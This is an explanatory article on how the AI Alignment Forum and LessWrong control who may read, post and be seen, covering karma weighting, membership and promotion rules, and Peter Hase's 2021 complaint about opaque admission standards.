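# Invitation-only forums and tiered spaces in AI alignment research

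## Who can read, write and be heard in alignment discussion?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than program their behaviour line by line, and a trained system can score well on every measure its developers used while pursuing something they never wanted. Alignment researchers study when that happens, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent it in systems more capable than the people checking them. Some do mathematics, some run experiments on language models, and many, especially in the early years, have argued in ordinary prose about how a very capable system would behave.

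A large share of alignment discussion took place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. As interest grew, the people running them restricted who could contribute directly and whose contributions most readers would see. Researchers also talked in invitation-only workshops, private chat channels and reading groups that chose their participants.

### Why the field talked on web forums

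History partly explains who takes part in alignment discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his blog essays on how to reason well. In LessWrong's guide for new users, the site's lead moderator writes that Yudkowsky had an ulterior motive: he hoped that better reasoning would help people think about AI, when most people found the idea of powerful and dangerous AI weird. So the people most willing to read an alignment argument were already on a forum.

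The choice of an online forum later became deliberate. The AI Alignment Forum's developers wrote in its October 2018 launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could do peer review faster and more comprehensively. In the revised FAQ of 2021, they expanded on these advantages, citing immediate publication, quality ratings from many readers at once, and work that anyone can share with a link. They also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on methods or on what counts as a result.

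Existing academic venues were a poor fit too. *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment work that falls between a blog post and a machine-learning conference paper. A companion post, *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, argues that traditional journals are slow and their editors often don't know the alignment literature, while machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding. It describes forums as extremely fast but often lacking deep expert review outside the most popular posts. The forum's developers and the journal's founders were each promoting their own venue, so their criticisms of other venues should be discounted somewhat. However, the journal's founders also complain that journals are slow, even though they had reason to present journals favourably.

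*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of how the wider field of AI safety formed, gives forums a large role. It traces the spread of the field's core ideas to online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more worried that, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. Either way, a decision about who may post on a forum matters more here than it would in chemistry, where forums are peripheral.

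### LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, karma and moderation

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. Anyone can read it or open an account, but regulars expect some familiarity with Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences. The new-user guide compares this to a mathematics conference, where people assume you know calculus.

The LessWrong team runs the Alignment Forum on the same software and database as LessWrong. The forum shows a selection of LessWrong's alignment content, and only its members, who numbered 50 to 100 at launch, can post there without review. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, the team announced a beta version in July 2018 and launched the full site that October, replacing the older Agent Foundations Forum.

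Karma is the score that a post, a comment or a user earns from other users' votes. The votes are not equal. In a table of vote strengths on LessWrong, jimrandomh and other contributors give an ordinary vote from a new user as one point, and an ordinary vote from someone with 1,000 karma as two. The gap is much wider for "strong" votes, which a user casts by holding the button down. A newcomer's strong vote counts for one point. It counts for six at 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000, and sixteen at 500,000. One strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma therefore outweighs the strong votes of nine newcomers. The idea is that people whose writing has earned respect should have more say over what others read. (On comments, users can also vote separately on whether they agree, so that a good argument for a wrong conclusion can still score well.)

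The site's staff moderate it by approving or rejecting contributions and by warning people, limiting how often they can post, or banning them, either by hand or by rule. LessWrong's moderators review every user's first comment, and the site limits new users to three comments a day and one post a week until they gain karma.

### Four things that "closed" can mean

Someone who calls alignment discussion closed may have any of four complaints in mind, and only one of them may apply to a given venue.

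The most obvious complaint is that outsiders cannot find out what people said. A second is that outsiders can follow the whole discussion but cannot add to it, or can do so only after somebody approves. A third is that a person may be free to publish and still have no readers, because the votes, the front page or an editor's selection directed everyone to other posts. LessWrong's moderators, for example, pick about three posts a week and email them to more than 30,000 subscribers, and other posts have to reach readers some other way. The last complaint is that outsiders are not in the room, or on the call, when people are thinking aloud and can still change their minds.

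A gate is any rule or decision that controls who can read, write or be heard. The table shows the usual arrangement for six kinds of venue, though individual workshops and groups differ.

| Venue | Who may read | Who may write | Whose writing becomes visible | Who may be in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | Anyone | Members directly; others after review or selection | Whatever members and moderators select, then karma | No room: discussion is in writing |
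| LessWrong | Anyone | Anyone with an account, after a first review | Karma, plus moderators' picks | No room: discussion is in writing |
| Academic conference | Usually anyone, once papers are online | Anyone may submit; reviewers decide | Organisers choose the talks and prizes | Anyone who registers and pays |
| Invitation-only workshop | Attendees, unless they publish notes | Invitees | Organisers set the agenda | Invitees |
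| Private chat channel | Channel members | Channel members | Every member sees every message, if they keep up | Channel members |
| Selective reading group | Often anyone for the texts; participants for the discussion | Participants | Organisers choose the readings | Accepted applicants |

The Alignment Forum looks less secretive in this table than the phrase "invitation-only forum" suggests, because it restricts who can write, not who can read. Everything on it also appears automatically on LessWrong (this is called crossposting), where non-members can reply. Members of a private chat channel can post with hardly any filter, but outsiders can't see what they write. A reader who spots a mistake on the Alignment Forum can therefore point it out in public, even if only on LessWrong, while outsiders can't correct an argument in a private channel if they don't know about it.

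LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also form a tiered space, in which the open site feeds the restricted one. Alignment Forum members can promote a LessWrong post or comment to their own site. A newcomer's work therefore has to be read on LessWrong before it can be promoted to the Alignment Forum.

People can leave a site because their posts get no response, even if nobody rejects them. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, who placed themselves near the top of the site's pecking order, said that getting no response to a post felt very discouraging and guessed that it was worse for everyone else.

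### Why growth creates pressure for gates

Specialists have limited time to read, however many posts appear. This hardly matters in a small community. The Alignment Forum's developers reported in 2021 that several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in almost three years, or around two posts and eight or nine comments a day. One diligent person could read all of it. When the volume is much higher, somebody has to decide what goes unread. Without a shared filter, each reader has to do this alone, duplicating the work of every other reader.

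The volume of writing has grown for a long time, and writing has recently become much easier to produce. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, fitted a trend to all submissions to arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before formal review. Monthly submissions grew by about 9% a year for three decades, doubling every eight years. The growth rate has changed twice since the pandemic. The first change, in mid-2022, came from the expansion of AI research and predates ChatGPT. The second coincides with the arrival of agentic AI, software that can carry out long tasks on its own. Single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology they rose by 44% even though the field's total output fell. These increases are roughly what one would expect if software had begun to do some of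 a co-author's work, although the counts don't measure the quality of the extra papers. ArXiv is not a forum, but readers of both have a growing amount of writing to sort through.

Newcomers raise a second problem, more of customs than of volume. The standard example is Usenet, a network of discussion groups that computer professionals, hobbyists and academics used through the 1980s. Every September, a new cohort of North American university students got access and annoyed the regulars with their blunders. Within some months, they had either learned how people behaved there or lost interest and left. Commercial internet providers began selling Usenet access to the general public in 1993, and AOL joined them in March 1994, so the influx of newcomers no longer ended. In January 1994, a user named Dave Fischer joked that September 1993 would go down in history as the September that never ended,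 and "Eternal September" became the name for the episode.

A steady flow of newcomers is much harder to absorb than a yearly wave. In a hypothetical group with 1,000 regulars, a newcomer needs six months to learn the customs. If 300 people arrive each September, they have all adapted or left by spring. If 300 arrive every month and stay, 1,800 people are still learning after half a year, and they outnumber the regulars. From then on, a newcomer mostly meets other newcomers and copies them.

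Eternal September is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The story comes from the people who were there first, and the name grew out of their grumbling about the customers of one commercial provider, Delphi. Complaints from regulars don't measure the quality of discussion, and the new arrivals, who had just gained access, presumably saw the matter differently. The episode does show fairly well that a large enough influx can overwhelm a community's informal ways of teaching its customs.

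Yudkowsky drew a stronger lesson in "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", which he posted on LessWrong in 2009, the year the site opened. He argued that good online communities die mainly "by refusing to defend themselves". In his account, one foolish but prolific person joins and the discussion gets slightly worse, especially if the person is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to reply. The community becomes a little less attractive to good newcomers. A second such person arrives, and the two start talking to each other. Then some of the old members leave, beginning with those who have the highest standards and the best alternatives, and the average quality falls again.

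Yudkowsky thought that communities let this happen because their members regard moderation as censorship. He argued that they picked up this attitude from universities, where it does little harm because tuition fees, grading and etiquette already keep most disruptive people out. He also blamed an egalitarian dislike of anyone who holds power over the group. He advised moderators to act well before they feel certain, and ordinary users to downvote a comment that seems poor without agonising over whether they merely disagree with it, because he bet that nine times out of ten the comment really is poor.

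The mechanism is plausible, but Yudkowsky supports it only with his memory of communities he had watched decline, and he doesn't count those that moderated firmly and declined anyway. He dismissed the danger of abusive moderators in a few lines, saying that people allege abuse more often than it occurs. One LessWrong user replied that the communities they had seen go bad were ruined by users who downvoted disagreement however good the argument, and by moderators who favored their friends. Both kinds of decline surely happen, but two people's recollections can't show which is more common.

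Yudkowsky's essay defends only downvotes and bans, which deal with bad contributions after they arrive. He did not propose that people should need approval before contributing. LessWrong's moderators still use his image of a well-kept garden to explain their work to newcomers, but they now review first contributions before approving them, and the Alignment Forum's membership rule is stricter still. Those steps need a better justification than the essay provides, because someone kept out from the start has had less chance to show what they can do than someone banned later.

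### The two claims

Defenders of access restrictions claim that they protect quality because specialists can talk without explaining the basics every time, good contributors stay, and readers can trust that what they see is worth their time. Testing this claim requires comparing discussion in a restricted forum with how the same people would have talked without the restrictions. Comparing it with discussion outside the forum is not enough, because a forum that admits only people who were already good contributors would look better even if the restrictions did nothing for them.

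Critics claim that gates entrench insiders. Those who arrived early choose who comes next and cast the heavier votes, and over time they may come to mistake agreement with themselves for quality. One reader thought even a draft of LessWrong's new-user guide read like instructions for auditioning for a "prestigious club", and was pleased when the moderators changed it. If the critics are right, gates should often turn away people or contributions that would have improved the discussion, and the people excluded should mostly be those who disagree with the insiders or don't know any of them. These wrongful exclusions are hard to count, since a rejected post usually leaves no public trace and a discouraged newcomer may never write one. A gate that keeps out a great deal of bad writing can also keep out the wrong people.

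## How does the Alignment Forum decide what appears on it, and why?

The Alignment Forum's basic rule, that anyone may read but few may post directly, comes from an earlier, smaller site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the mathematics of safe AI, set up that site in late 2014. Its first post, *Welcome!*, said that anyone could read the site but that posting and commenting would be "invite-only", and that outsiders would probably have to wait until at least early 2015 to take part. MIRI had results that were easy to write up for people who knew the background but laborious to write up for others, so a forum whose members knew the background would let it share them sooner.

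MIRI's organisers explained in *Welcome, new contributors!* in March 2015 that many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). An invitation-only site that everyone could read was more open than that group. Other users had been writing on LessWrong. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

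The public launch followed on 18 March 2015, with MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). The administrators had consulted the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and they planned a gradual route to membership for newcomers. Someone who signed up with a Facebook account could post a link to work published elsewhere, which only members could see at first. Once one member had "liked" it, other members could reply, and after two likes it became public. People who linked to good work of their own could expect an invitation. The later Alignment Forum kept the principle that outsiders advance when insiders approve of particular things they have written.

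The old forum also restricted topics, which caused more argument than the invitations did. Its draft rules listed recent advances in AI and machine learning as off-topic. One LessWrong user replied that MIRI could enjoy its "ivory tower" without them, and argued that safety theory would go wrong if it developed apart from the systems engineers were building. A MIRI researcher answered that the forum would welcome a post on whether deep learning could learn human values, but not one on its performance at standard tasks, and the organisers softened the wording. The critic was at least partly right, since when the successor site launched three years later, its developers described the old forum's subject as one approach among several and wanted people working on the others to join the conversation.

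They announced that successor on 10 July 2018, in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, calling it a "semi-private forum". The old site had been hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to get into, so the two teams rebuilt it on LessWrong's code. During the beta, a few administrators invited the members and could tag good LessWrong comments to appear on the new site. The first person to reply to the announcement complained of "even more explicit status stratification" on LessWrong, but rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialist sections. Many of the first day's posts came from MIRI's summer fellows programme, an in-person event whose selected participants had spent the day turning their ideas into blog posts.

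The full site opened on 29 October 2018 and absorbed the old forum's posts. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, presented the design as a compromise between specialists' need for a place to talk to each other and newcomers' need for a public place to learn and prove themselves. Under the launch rules, any member, not just administrators, could bring a LessWrong post or comment onto the forum.

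### How the two sites fit together

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database and user accounts, so an Alignment Forum post is in effect a LessWrong post with a mark on it. The Alignment Forum shows only marked items, so it can only be the stricter of the two.

An item appears on the Alignment Forum if a member posts it there, if a member or administrator promotes it from LessWrong, or if the staff accept it from a review queue. The developers' revised guide to the site, *Welcome & FAQ!* (August 2021), lists posting without review and promotion as a member's two powers. Promotion is the more unusual power, since publishing in a journal doesn't give a scientist the right to add other people's papers to it. The LessWrong team has compared membership to sitting on a conference committee or editing a journal, and has said that most people with posts on the Alignment Forum are not members.

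Once any work by a user who isn't a member has reached the Alignment Forum, their votes start to count there and they can reply directly to comments on that piece.

| | Post without review | Votes count on the Alignment Forum | Promote others' work | Admit members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong user with nothing promoted | No | No | No | No |
| LessWrong user with promoted work | Only replies to comments on that work | Yes | No | No |
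| Member | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two sites keep separate karma. If votes from people with Alignment Forum standing add 20 points to a post and votes from everyone else add 45, LessWrong readers see a main score of 65 with a smaller 20 beside it, and Alignment Forum readers see only the 20. A post that is popular with general LessWrong users but not with specialists will therefore look successful on LessWrong but not on the Alignment Forum.

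The guide's rule of thumb is that a thought someone would raise at a research workshop, or with a colleague in their lab, is welcome on the Forum. The developers also surveyed 34 people they had invited to the beta, asking how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they read). New theoretical work averaged 4.4, new machine-learning work 4.2 and informal discussion of research methods 4.1. Summaries of existing research averaged 3.7, and informal discussion of very basic questions about advanced AI averaged 3.3. Forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive averaged 2.2, unless they bore on alignment work. Newcomers often write about basic questions or forecasts, so the ranking puts them at some disadvantage before anyone judges the quality of their writing.

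For major decisions, LessWrong's staff answer to an independent board of representatives from the main alignment organisations and some unaffiliated people. The guide doesn't name the people on the board or define a major decision. At launch, the team had described a more concrete arrangement, in which the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, MIRI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley would each supply a moderator who could invite members. The team thought those moderators would know the field better than the people who built the website. This was a sensible division of labour, but it would also have let four established organisations choose many of the forum's members.

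### A member's post and an outsider's comment

When a member publishes a post on the Alignment Forum, it appears immediately there and on LessWrong, and nobody reviews it first. Members can comment on either site, and their Alignment Forum comments also appear on LessWrong. Everyone else can comment on LessWrong. Members can ignore a poor post or vote it down, but it stays on the Alignment Forum despite that site's higher standards, because the forum vets authors when they become members and doesn't vet each post.

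A doctoral student who isn't an Alignment Forum member reads the post on LessWrong, finds a mistake and points it out in a comment there. If he is new to LessWrong, a moderator has to approve the comment first. The author may see it and reply, and other LessWrong users can vote on it. Someone who reads only the Alignment Forum doesn't see the comment yet.

If a member or administrator sees the comment and thinks it's good, they promote it. The correction then appears on the Alignment Forum below the post it corrects. The student still owns the comment, can answer replies on either site, and begins to earn Alignment Forum karma. If this keeps happening, the software recommends the student to the moderators as a possible member, at least under the rules Habryka described at launch.

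The comment may also never be promoted. Promotion is voluntary and no one has to decide against it, so the student gets no rejection or explanation. He can't tell whether members read the comment and thought it was wrong or never opened the page. The team has acknowledged that a few members do almost all the promoting. One member wrote in 2021 that they had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post. Another, who had used the site for a while, hadn't known that people regularly promoted comments from LessWrong. An outsider's chance of promotion therefore depends heavily on what those few members read.

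Since August 2021 the student has also been able to submit the comment on the Alignment Forum itself. In a notice to non-members, the forum promises a decision within three days and, if it rejects the submission, an explanation of at least one sentence. The comment appears on LessWrong immediately, whatever the decision. Users can find their pending submissions on their profile page, according to the confirmation message Bloom wrote for the site, *AF Non Member Submission Success*.

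The queue had less effect on what could appear on the forum than on what happened to everything else. Before it existed, most outsiders' contributions met with silence. Now a writer who uses the queue gets an answer, and can dispute a bad one. However, the staff base their decisions partly on the reaction on LessWrong. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, a piece is probably a good fit if several members are already discussing it there. This signal is easy to check and fairly sensible, but it helps most with work that members had already noticed. It doesn't help a good post by an unknown writer that no member has opened, which is the kind of post that most needs the queue.

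### How many members, and who gets in

The revised guide from August 2021 repeated the launch FAQ's estimate of 50 to 100 members. The guide was still online in November 2026, with its 2021 figures for members, posts and comments unchanged.

Explaining in the 2018 document why the field needed a new website, the developers wrote that no existing site could host discussion among "the 50-100 people working in the field", the same range given for the forum's membership. By their count, the forum at launch had room for more or less every alignment researcher, and the restriction mainly kept out people who weren't doing alignment research. Three years later, several hundred researchers had contributed, but the membership range hadn't changed. The figure is rough, and the developers may simply have copied it from one document to the next. But they had written in 2018 that the group would grow "rarely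 and slowly", and if it did, the forum became exclusive largely because its membership barely grew while the field expanded.

Activity exceeded early expectations. The 34 people in the beta survey predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. In 2021, the forum averaged about two posts and nearly nine comments a day. These totals cover several hundred people, most of whom were not members and reached the site through promotion, so they don't show that members wrote more than they had predicted.

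The recommended way to become a member is to write a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong and have it promoted to the Alignment Forum. Administrators watch both sites and may eventually offer membership. *Welcome & FAQ!* says that working on alignment for a living is not enough, "even if you are doing really great work". An offer is likely only after several existing members are excited about a person's work. The developers say the bar is high because members can promote material, which requires more trust than posting does.

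A moderator who took over admissions at one point wrote that nobody had previously been paying active attention to promoting posts and comments or adding members. Ahead of a blogging day at MIRI's summer programme, the moderator went through a pile of old applications and approved three or four people. The moderator described roughly three ways in: writing comments on LessWrong that got promoted, being known to the moderator for good alignment work, or attending an event whose attendees the moderators thought should be members. To judge comments, the moderator asked whether they would reliably promote things like this, or had already done so.

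That test is a good one because it directly addresses the purpose of membership. Name recognition and event attendance are harder to defend on those grounds. They may well identify able people, but they favour those whom the moderators have already heard of or someone has already invited to an event. A stranger has only the slow route through promotion, which nobody actively managed for some time.

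The forum also had an application form, on which the team warned that it accepted very few new members and suggested posting on LessWrong instead. The team later explained that it used the applications to inform occasional rounds of invitations and did not reply to them individually. One researcher who applied several times had understandably expected an answer.

The Alignment Forum does not publish a clear standard for membership. Someone who had helped design the system explained in 2021 that it is hard to tell who would make a suitable member. The designers had therefore settled for a high and unpredictable bar and tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, since anyone could post on LessWrong and hope for promotion. The same person admitted that this was not working very well. The two parts of the plan conflict, because if specialists prefer to read the Alignment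 Forum, then appearing there matters, and so does the power to decide who else appears there.

### The designers' reasons, and how well they hold up

In 2021 the LessWrong team defended the design at length in reply to a public complaint about membership. Its main argument was that specialists wanted a closed forum. The researchers it consulted before building the site had an "almost universal consensus" that they wouldn't take part in an open online forum, because nearly all such forums are bad. Restricted membership was almost the whole attraction for them, because they could trust that whatever they saw was worth reading and could send a link to a colleague without worrying about what else was on the page.

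This is a serious reason, since a forum for specialists is useless if they stay away. But it rests on what people told the developers they would do, and what they did seems a little different. By the team's account, many of the researchers it most wanted were already reading LessWrong regularly, even though LessWrong is open. The beta survey also showed little sign that the link with LessWrong discouraged people. The 34 respondents rated whether it would make them contribute less or more, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The median was 3 and the average 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. However, the respondents had all accepted an invitation and filled in a survey, so anyone LessWrong had put off was probably missing.

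The researchers seem to have objected to reading unfiltered discussion, and a forum can filter what specialists see without much restricting who may write. In reply to the beta announcement, one user suggested a more radical version of this. Everyone would define their own karma score and their own view of LessWrong by choosing whose judgement counted, and the Alignment Forum would be one such view among many. Nobody would need to be admitted. The drawback is that specialists would no longer share a page, so a researcher couldn't assume that colleagues had seen the same posts. A common page is useful in a small field, and somebody probably does have to choose what goes on it, but more people could do the choosing, and the power to choose could be separate from the right to post.

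Another reason the team attached the new forum to LessWrong was that doing so gave it an audience from the first day. People rarely get into the habit of checking several websites, and earlier alignment forums had usually failed because too few people turned up. In 2021, the team thought that a fully separate site might still lose its critical mass, and that they didn't have the staff to run one.

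The argument is plausible, though the nearest precedent doesn't clearly support it. The new site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, but the old forum's narrow subject and awkward software could explain that as well as a shortage of people could. Linking the new site to LessWrong also brought back the problem that MIRI had left LessWrong to escape. An academic who wanted to comment on an alignment post once again had to do it on a site about rationality, with all its other interests on display. The team said it had discussed this risk to the field's reputation more than almost anything else and had decided to accept it. A need for more participants is a reason to link the two sites, but taken alone it would count against keeping the membership small.

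Critics asked why the forum didn't let people in on trial, or review everything that outsiders sent. The team estimated that giving feedback on every item would take two or three people working full time. It also argued that people hate losing something they have had, and almost everyone it consulted expected those who failed a trial to be disappointed or angry. In an ordinary review queue, a writer may spend dozens of hours on a post, get no votes or replies while waiting, and then have it rejected. Writers who post to LessWrong first get some response straight away, with promotion to the Alignment Forum as a bonus.

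The team partly refuted its own argument a few months later by building a queue. Submissions go up on LessWrong while the staff decide, which avoids the worst of the problem because the writer's time isn't wasted. The queue also takes much less work than giving full feedback, since a rejection needs only one sentence. The earlier labour estimate had assumed that the staff would answer everybody. At the time, the team was getting one or two requests a month for promotion, and it thought it could handle ten times that. Perhaps there were so few because hardly anyone knew they could ask. Even so, the labour involved is a good reason not to review every LessWrong comment, but it doesn't justify refusing to review the few that their writers submit.

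The team had a point about resentment, but it compared a trial that ends in rejection with a system in which nobody gets rejected. The real alternative was a system in which people heard nothing, and that had just led to a public complaint. It would help to know how many people have used the queue, how many submissions the staff accepted and how often they met the three-day limit, because a queue that rejected almost everybody with a one-sentence reply might well have caused the resentment the team feared.

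The last reason came from the person who had helped design the system and conceded that it wasn't working well. This person expected that opening the forum to everyone would bring many more poor posts and especially poor comments. The forum might do well for a while and then slowly get worse. Somebody would then have to start taking privileges away, which is much harder than opening up a closed forum.

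People surely do object more to losing a right to post than to being given one. But starting closed only makes sense as a precaution if someone later checks whether it is safe to open. The forum took one clear step towards opening, the queue of 2021, but its published membership range stayed the same. Starting closed also has effects that are hard to undo. Researchers who can't join may settle elsewhere and not try again, and members get used to the existing group. Closing later is also possible, as LessWrong showed when it began to review its newcomers more strictly. After reading the rest of the discussion, the same designer was "fairly swayed" that outsiders should have more direct access, but didn't know how to arrange it without a lot of extra work.

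Together, these reasons make a decent case for a filtered page attached to a large open site, which is most of what the Alignment Forum is. They make a much weaker case for a membership that hardly grew, applications that nobody answered, and promotion that depended on who happened to be reading. Those look more like the results of a small team having too much to do. Some of the people who would have benefited if the team had done more were bound to be good researchers. The writer of one comment under *Welcome & FAQ!* accepts that kind of loss, describing a site where researchers can trust everything they read "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good work that the forum leaves out.

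### A forum its founders thought of closing

LessWrong's moderators announced stricter rules for the open site in a post dated 4 April 2023 in the site's *LW Moderation* index. A user replied that the rules fit poorly with crossposting. To the user, it seemed strange to expect people to have read Yudkowsky's Sequences before they could write on the Alignment Forum about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

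Habryka answered that the Alignment Forum "was never intended as the central place for all AI Alignment discussion". When the team founded it, he wrote, almost everyone in the field had read the Sequences, and the aim was to have any public place for discussion. Now that the field was much bigger, he rather wished alignment researchers had somewhere else to go, so that LessWrong would be freer to shape its own culture and assume more shared background. He expected changes in the coming months. The team might rename the forum, start a broader and more independent one, or shut the Alignment Forum down and let other people fill the gap.

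The word "never" is hard to reconcile with what the team had published. In the launch FAQ, the team envisioned a single online hub where alignment researchers would discuss "all ideas in the field", and in the 2021 revision it hoped the site would be the field's foremost place for discussion and publication, as well as its archive. Habryka's description makes more sense for 2018, when everyone the team saw as part of the field would have fitted on the membership list and already shared a reading list. A hub for that group was then also a hub for the field. By 2023 the field had outgrown the group, but the forum still had rules written for that smaller group.

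The forum has since kept its name and stayed open. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites, still listed the AI Alignment Forum among its projects when it asked for donations to cover 2026. It also warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. In 2025, its programmers working on LessWrong mainly rebuilt the site's code, improved its moderation tools and redesigned the front page feed. The amount of new material posted to LessWrong had more than tripled, which makes it harder for a few volunteers to spot what deserves promotion.

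The public guide to the Alignment Forum suggests that the site has had less attention. Its reading list for beginners has four series of posts. Readers commented that the list had nothing on interpretability and left out the courses that newcomers now take. One of them had started with the first series, as the page advised, and found it a confusing introduction. A team member agreed that the list needed work, said they planned to spend more time on the forum soon, and offered to paste in a better paragraph if anyone wrote one.

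One user argued on LessWrong that the threshold for submitting to the Alignment Forum was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum, and would stay so whatever the team called it. The complaint was technically out of date, since anyone has been able to submit since August 2021. But another user in the 2023 discussion had also believed they weren't allowed to post there, almost two years after the submission queue opened. If frequent LessWrong users don't know about the queue, it is unlikely to help a researcher arriving from a university.

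## What happened when an outside researcher tried to join?

Peter Hase, a doctoral student in interpretability at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, tried for about half a year to join the Alignment Forum. He described the attempt in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (Hase, 2021), the complaint that prompted the LessWrong team's long defence of its design. Moderators and members answered him at length underneath, so both sides are on record.

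### Three applications

Hase began writing a survey of interpretability research in August 2020, and Owen Shen of the University of California, San Diego, joined him. Shen was already a member of the Alignment Forum. Hase applied to join using the forum's application form, probably around October, but nobody replied. He applied again before the end of the year, adding that he did interpretability research and was partway through a PhD, and again got no reply.

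In December, Shen wrote to a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the survey on LessWrong, where the team could promote it. Shen and Hase politely declined because Shen could publish it on the Alignment Forum from his own account. Hase then applied a third time, explaining that he was writing with a member, and again heard nothing. A week before the survey was due to appear, Shen contacted a moderator again. Hase learned only then that people usually became members through LessWrong.

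Shen published the survey, *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (Hase and Shen, 2021), on 9 April. Hase was a co-author, but he couldn't answer comments under it on the Alignment Forum. A moderator had offered to promote any replies he wrote on LessWrong, which Hase acknowledged would have solved the problem, but in the end Shen handled the forum's comments and the corrections. When Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, posted a draft summary of the survey, Shen said he would pass it on in case Hase wanted to clarify anything. When another reader brought up a book on the subject, Shen, who hadn't read it, said that perhaps Hase had.

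Shah's draft called the survey "great" and recommended reading it. A week or two after publication, Shen asked the moderators whether it had changed anything. One said it hadn't, and that Hase would get the same attention on LessWrong, where members would probably promote most of his posts anyway. It turned out that nobody on the team was responsible for admitting people. The moderator didn't want to decide alone and promised to ask the others, but soon wrote back that they were too busy to look into it for a few weeks and that Hase and Shen should try someone else. Hase then decided to write the complaint.

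### What the moderators admitted

Habryka, who answered for the team, apologised and admitted that a software fault, not a policy, had stopped the researcher from answering questions about his own survey. The site already let the first author of a post reply to comments on it without being a member, but the programmers hadn't given co-authors the same permission. He said he would fix it that night.

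Habryka also admitted that the process had failed. The moderator Shen knew was Ben Pace, who had little to do with the Alignment Forum. Shen had written to him on Facebook Messenger, and Pace, busy with other projects, had treated the requests as a chat among friends. Habryka said that anyone who used the chat button in the corner of the site usually got an answer within 24 hours, even at Christmas. Hase hadn't realised the button was for chat, and Shen had switched it off years earlier and forgotten about it.

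This explains the slow replies to Shen's messages, but Hase's three applications went unanswered because the team didn't reply to applications individually. Hase had reached the moderators only through a friend, which he thought raised questions of fairness. He also warned the team against looking like an "old boys' club", since so much depended on whom the moderators trusted. Habryka replied that going through a friend had caused the delay. Perhaps it had, but without the friend Hase would have had only his unanswered applications and a button he didn't recognise.

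Hase asked whether his own record was good enough. Habryka said the team had considered it and decided that it wasn't yet. He called the survey great, but said the team would want more papers closely related to alignment, or very good references. His third admission was that the moderators might have a blind spot. He said interpretability work was easier to publish in ordinary computer science journals than the more theoretical alignment research, so he and probably the other moderators missed much of it. He had recently come to think interpretability was more important, and thought he might one day "feel really silly" for judging that Hase fell short.

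The software fault took an evening to fix, and a team can learn to answer its messages. A blind spot is harder to fix because the people best placed to point it out haven't been admitted. Interpretability was already well known at the time. Hase and Shen noted in their introduction that it had drawn more video views than any other area at the previous year's ACL, a leading conference on language processing. If moderators could underrate a subject that popular, they could probably underrate a smaller one too.

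### Four concerns

Hase's first concern was that the forum was losing people who would have contributed. He accepted that it should have a standard, even a very high one, but he wanted applicants to know what it was, and suggested publishing acceptance rates or examples of successful track records. Habryka replied that the specialists had asked for a closed forum, and that outsiders' good comments still reached it from LessWrong. Hase agreed that this might keep wrongful exclusions low, but he didn't know whether it did, and Habryka offered no figures to show either way.

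Membership mattered a good deal to Hase, though the forum's designers had hoped it would matter little. Members could join a conversation whenever they liked, but Hase would have had to post each comment on LessWrong and see whether anyone moved it to the forum. He called this a "waiting-and-hoping game". Habryka said that promoting a good, relevant comment usually took less than a day, but Hase had no way of knowing that until he complained.

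His second concern was how other AI researchers would react. He wrote that most of them still thought worries about AI's long-term dangers were fringe. Candidates for professorships kept the subject out of their job talks because they expected to lose an offer over it, "except maybe at Berkeley". If those researchers heard that the field's main forum was closed to them, they would take the field even less seriously. Habryka wasn't very worried, since most academic discussion also took place in closed venues and the forum had made alignment discussion much more public than before.

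The third was that LessWrong was the only way in. Hase had an academic audience on Twitter, and he hadn't wanted his survey to appear only on a site that he took to be about rationality, as he thought most newcomers did. He suggested giving the Alignment Forum two channels, one for members and one for new posters, so that members could pick out good work without leaving the site. He also asked why the team didn't admit more members if it needed LessWrong's users to help with the sorting.

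Habryka again pointed to the risk of too few readers and, above all, the shortage of staff. He added that he thought LessWrong's culture was healthy for alignment research. He would have loved a small group dedicated to the Alignment Forum, but a big change was unlikely until he had one. His answer is believable, but it doesn't quite address Hase's last question, because more members could have shared the work of promotion without new staff.

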